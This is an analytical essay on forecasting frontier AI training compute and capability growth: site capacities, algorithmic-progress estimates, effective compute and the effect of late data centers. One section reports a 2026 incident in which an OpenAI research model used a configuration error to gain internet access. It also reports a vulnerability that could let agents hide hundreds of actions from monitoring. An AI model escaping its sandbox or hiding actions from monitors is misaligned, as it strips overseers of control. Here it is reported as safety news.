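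Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Distant sites can generate attempts and send them back as text, which takes very little bandwidth. The main site only needs to send them an updated model occasionally. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, a developer's total capacity may therefore matter more than the size of its largest campus.

Training across several of Anthropic's Amazon sites could raise the ceiling on a single run. New Carlisle has about 818,000 H100e, enough for 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization. Epoch's June 2026 edition projects 510,000 H100e for Amazon's Madison Mega Site in Mississippi by late September 2026 and gives 170,000 for Amazon's site in Ridgeland, in the same state. Together, the three sites could reach 7.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP under the same assumptions, before accounting for time lost while sites wait for one another.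 Nothing public shows that Anthropic has run them as one system.

Tootoonchian's account is also the best evidence that frontier developers train this way, and it describes a run from 2024. There is no public information on how widely they used the method for the models they trained in 2025 and 2026, or over what distances.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A developer with working chips and power can also decide not to proceed with a planned run. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, the company strengthened its defenses, partly by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal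 use of the models on October 1, with internet access barred during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

Neither satellite images nor sales records would have shown the pause. In the million-H100e example, each lost week removes 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 70% of the compute used in the Grok 4 run. OpenAI's actual loss may have been smaller, because it could still use chips to serve customers or to work on less capable models. The pause lasted less than a month, so it would have delayed a large run without changing the size of the largest run OpenAI could eventually do.

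More pauses are plausible. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed on October 22 that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. A forecast that assumes a developer trains without interruption on its newest chips is therefore more optimistic than the record of 2026 supports.

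### The missing figures for 2026

The best test of all these adjustments would be to compare the ceilings with the largest runs of 2026, but no reliable estimate of a closed 2026 model's training compute is available. Epoch AI notes that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Its work from November 4 to December 3, 2026, listed in *Our latest work*, includes a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on real work tasks, but no estimate of either model's training compute. Informal guesses for 2026 models go above 10²⁷ FLOP, but outsiders can't check them because the companies haven't disclosed chip counts or run lengths.

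Even the estimates for 2025 are often weak. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it labels this figure speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 0.5 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it starts from Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which leaves a range from 0.11 × 10²⁶ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Without better figures, nobody outside OpenAI can check Epoch's prediction about GPT-6, and outsiders can't tell whether the largest training runs have kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2026. Epoch's June edition lists New Carlisle as the largest site in April 2026, with about 690,000 H100e, enough for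 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. A run of the size the trend implies was therefore physically possible, but that doesn't mean any developer carried one out.

The missing data also leaves the share of chips used in a single run uncertain. The estimate of a fifth to a half comes from one OpenAI run in 2024, before reinforcement learning took up much compute. If that share has since halved, the practical limit on a run is half as large for the same number of chips. Disclosing the chip count, dates and number format of one run from 2026 would improve such forecasts more than another round of satellite images.

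## What compute forecasts say about capability growth

More chips can make AI more capable in three ways. A developer can use more operations to train a model, run more experiments to find better training methods, or let the finished model do more computation on each task. Better methods then increase the capability gained from each training operation. A compute forecast covers only the chips, so predicting capabilities from it also requires knowing how fast the methods improve and whether they would keep improving if chips arrived more slowly.

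### Effective compute

Forecasters combine the size of training runs and the quality of the methods in one number:

Effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute older methods would need to get the same result. Most writers call its growth algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. If methods also became three times as efficient each year for four years, that multiplied the gain by about 80, so effective compute grew about 800,000-fold.

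The next table compounds two rates of algorithmic progress over three years. Fourfold growth in training compute is close to the recent trend, and 2.5-fold growth would be a slowdown.

| Training compute per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 3 times | 1,700 times |
| 4 times | 6 times | 14,000 times |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 420 times |
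| 2.5 times | 6 times | 3,400 times |

With the same hardware, the faster rate of algorithmic progress gives eight times as much effective compute. This more than offsets the slowdown, leaving twice as much effective compute (3,400 versus 1,700).

The difference looks smaller when measured as capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, and the paper's central estimate implies that each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 points. At that rate, the first two rows of the table correspond to gains of 1.25 and 1.60 points, or about 1.2 and 1.5 times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

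### How fast the methods improve

To separate algorithmic progress from larger training runs, Ho and colleagues started with three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so the differences between them show what compute does by itself. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. They then took successive frontier models, subtracted the improvement that larger runs explain, and had 0.297 points a year left over:

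exp(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9

That is about sixfold a year. The weak point is the 0.168, which comes from only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone would give an estimate of fourfold progress, and using Llama 3.1 alone would give 20-fold.

Other researchers have used quite different evidence. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran a regression on 809 models and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They found that progress shared by all developers was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or by about 3.5 a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate.

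*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. MIRI drew trend lines through the models that reached each level with the least compute.

Two groups trained models themselves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern improvements from small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public training data from different years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of the earlier estimates and adds a best guess.

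| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Pre-training of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, partly extrapolated | 2.1 times | Not given |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | 3.5 times | Not given |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5 times | 2–37 |
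| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10 times | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Matching an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | 2–200 for the next year |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. This method doesn't help anyone build a model better than the best existing one, so MIRI's rate is too high for forecasting the frontier. The rates from the two sets of training experiments are probably too low, because they leave out post-training, the source of much recent progress. A range of 3 to 10 times a year seems reasonable for frontier models,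 though the evidence doesn't exclude values well outside it.

### Whether the methods need more chips

The table of effective compute treats hardware and methods as independent. If better methods depend on having more compute, a hardware slowdown would also slow progress in methods.

Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic improvements save more compute in larger training runs, at least for the biggest change of the past decade. Around 2017 developers began to replace an older type of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer. In small training runs, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the large runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better division of compute between parameters and data, which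 also matters more in large runs, reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. Together the two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. Most other improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

On this account, much of what looks like a stream of new inventions comes from two old ones, whose benefits grow as training runs get larger. Progress would then slow if the runs stopped growing. But the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the result for 2023 extrapolates about 100,000-fold beyond them, so small errors in the slope could change it a great deal.

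The Dwarkesh Podcast experiments point to data instead. From 2019 to 2025, better data gave a factor of 12 and better model designs a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the two gives 44, but using the newest data and design together gave only about 15, so the gains overlap. All the runs were small, at 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, and careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text as well. Progress from data could continue without larger training runs as long as developers can find or generate good data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow AI-driven progress without stopping it.

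Compute also affects progress through experiments. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers need large tests to find out which ideas work, and a developer short of chips can run fewer of these tests.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without new hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, considers the shortage of experimental compute one of the strongest objections to this possibility but finds it unconvincing. Epoch AI's review leans toward accepting the objection, because no existing model of a software intelligence explosion accounts for methods whose benefits appear only in larger training runs. Answering the question would require an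 experiment in which researchers at a frontier developer had to work with much less compute, and neither side has one.

### What a compute slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues take the view that experiments are the limit and work out what follows. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute used for experiments. If training and experiments each keep the same share of research compute, then:

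Growth in time horizon = c × growth in research compute

Both growth rates are logarithmic. The constant *c* combines the direct effect of a larger training run with the indirect effect of more experiments. The paper's values give *c* = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.885. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles about every 7 months, which matches METR's trend for 2019 to 2025. The doubling time is 10 months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year and 14 months if it grows twofold.

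They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, an AI agent that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown starts.

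The supporting evidence is modest. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, time horizons rise fairly steadily with training compute, with some leveling off in the largest models. If that leveling off is real, the delays get longer. For week-long tasks, the delay grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

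A larger problem is that the model assumes that past growth was steady. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and noted METR's own evidence that the time horizon's doubling time had fallen from 7 months to 4. Nothing in the compute record suggests that OpenAI's research compute also began growing twice as fast then. New reasoning methods probably caused most of the acceleration, so progress can speed up without a matching change in hardware.

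Forecasts depend as much on the growth rate before a slowdown as on the slowdown itself. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) calculates that reaching month-long tasks would take about eight doublings of task length from OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. That would take until late 2029 at the old rate, or until the second half of 2027 at one doubling every four months. At the faster rate, a slowdown that begins in 2028 would come too late to delay that milestone. METR expects limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, but also expects more work on algorithms to make up part of the loss.

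There are good reasons to plan for a slowdown in compute growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build, and that investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next step. The slowdown hadn't appeared in the leading developers' spending by late 2026, when Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

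### How much of past progress came from compute

Mertens and colleagues provide the best evidence that compute drives performance at the frontier. They attribute 80 to 90% of frontier models' performance to training compute, and calculate that larger training runs alone could explain the whole rise in the top MMLU-Pro score between their first and last periods. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold.

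The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which is uncertain. The study estimates that training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the top models of the two periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP by the study's formula. GPT-4.5 would then have taken about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly ten times the top of the range implied by Epoch's estimates of its chips and training time. In the regression, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. If the lower figures for GPT-4.5 are right, a factor of about 2.2 in its odds of a correct answer came from something other than compute.

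Ho and colleagues' figures also imply a smaller role for compute. Fourfold growth in training compute adds 0.23 points a year and better methods add 0.30, so larger training runs account for a little under half of the growth in capability.

GPT-5 is strong evidence against using the size of training runs as a guide to capability. Its final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but it came out six months later and scores 0.56 points higher, about as much as the frontier usually gains in a year. With GPT-4.5's methods, the same gain would have taken about 28 times as much training compute. Epoch AI observes more generally that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and considers better data the most likely reason.

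The best reply is that OpenAI's compute was still growing, but most of it went to work other than final training runs. Its newer models also use more compute on each task. The reasoning model o1 scores 0.51 points above GPT-4o, and Gundlach and colleagues note that gains from reasoning come with much higher inference costs.

A developer's total capacity is therefore a better guide to its progress than the size of its largest training run, but two developers with equal capacity can get very different results. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the major developers' models, after allowing for the developer and release date.

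### The biological-anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast that used effective compute to predict when AI would match human abilities. She estimated the compute needed to train such a system from several biological comparisons, such as the computing capacity of a human brain. She then projected when developers would have that much compute, with her forecast centered on the 2050s.

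Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, compares the assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's forecast and in Tom Davidson's later version with actual outcomes. It draws on a report card by John Crox that uses Epoch's data. AI spending and the price of compute were both close to the forecast, but algorithmic progress was not.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch's later figures |
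| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 comes from dividing the forecast's 3.6 by 1.3, and Alexander doesn't state it himself. The forecast didn't include the trend towards longer training runs, which explains at least part of the gap in the first row.

Suppose AI needs a million times more effective compute to reach some goal. That would take 10.8 years at the forecast's growth rates and 5.8 years at Epoch's. Correcting only the forecast's rate for training compute shortens the time to 9.0 years, while correcting only its rate for algorithmic progress shortens it to 6.5 years.

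Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for more general AI. Alexander attributes the miss to the image task being easy and having less room for improvement than frontier AI. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticized the model for using single values where it needed ranges. A range would have helped here, since the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

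This tests only the growth rates. The biological comparisons can't be checked until someone builds such a system. The threefold rate for algorithmic progress is also an estimate, for which Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. If Epoch's newer guess of 10 is right, Cotra's figure was even further off.

AI 2027's compute forecast has been close so far, but the scenario erred in the other direction on capability, predicting faster growth than occurred. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace when each category counted equally. When each prediction counted equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and they were probably more accurate than the rest, since giving them more weight raised the average. The project says most of its uncertainty about timelines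 comes from how capable a given amount of compute will make AI. Both forecasts were more accurate about hardware than about the capability it would produce.

### A large site that opens a year late

Suppose a site slips by a year and its developer can't rent other chips in the meantime. If the site would have supplied a share *s* of the developer's compute, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, the developer falls behind by:

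Delay in years = −ln(1 − s) / ln(g)

Anthropic is a useful example because so much of its compute was at one site. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 470,000 of Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million H100e, or 39%. With fourfold compute growth and threefold algorithmic progress, *g* is 12, and a one-year delay at New Carlisle would have put Anthropic about 2.4 months behind. The table also includes OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, which then had about 250,000 of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, and a case in which every new site is a year late.

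| What opens a year late | Share of compute missing | Algorithms improve 3 times a year regardless | Algorithms improve 6 times a year regardless | Algorithms slow in proportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | 14% | 0.7 months | 0.6 months | 1.3 months |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | 39% | 2.4 months | 1.9 months | 4.3 months |
| Every new site | 75% | 6.7 months | 5.2 months | 12 months |

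The last column follows Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which capability can't advance faster than compute allows, so *g* is just 4. This column overstates the effect of a single slip, because algorithms take time to fall behind when experiments are cut. All the rows assume the developer keeps dividing its compute between research and customers as before. A developer could protect its research by serving fewer customers, but it would lose revenue.

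At METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, a 4.3-month delay means an agent can handle tasks only about two-thirds as long as it otherwise could. The delay also shrinks as other sites open. If Anthropic's compute quadrupled over the following year, the same missing chips would be 10% of the total and the delay would be less than a month, even in the last column.

Uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters more than any one of these sites. Over three years, sixfold rather than threefold annual progress multiplies effective compute by eight, which equals ten months of growth in effective compute at the slower rate. A single site matters most when a planned model needs a very large training run that no other site can handle. If the developer can't split the run, that model could be a year late, while the developer's other research would lose much less time.
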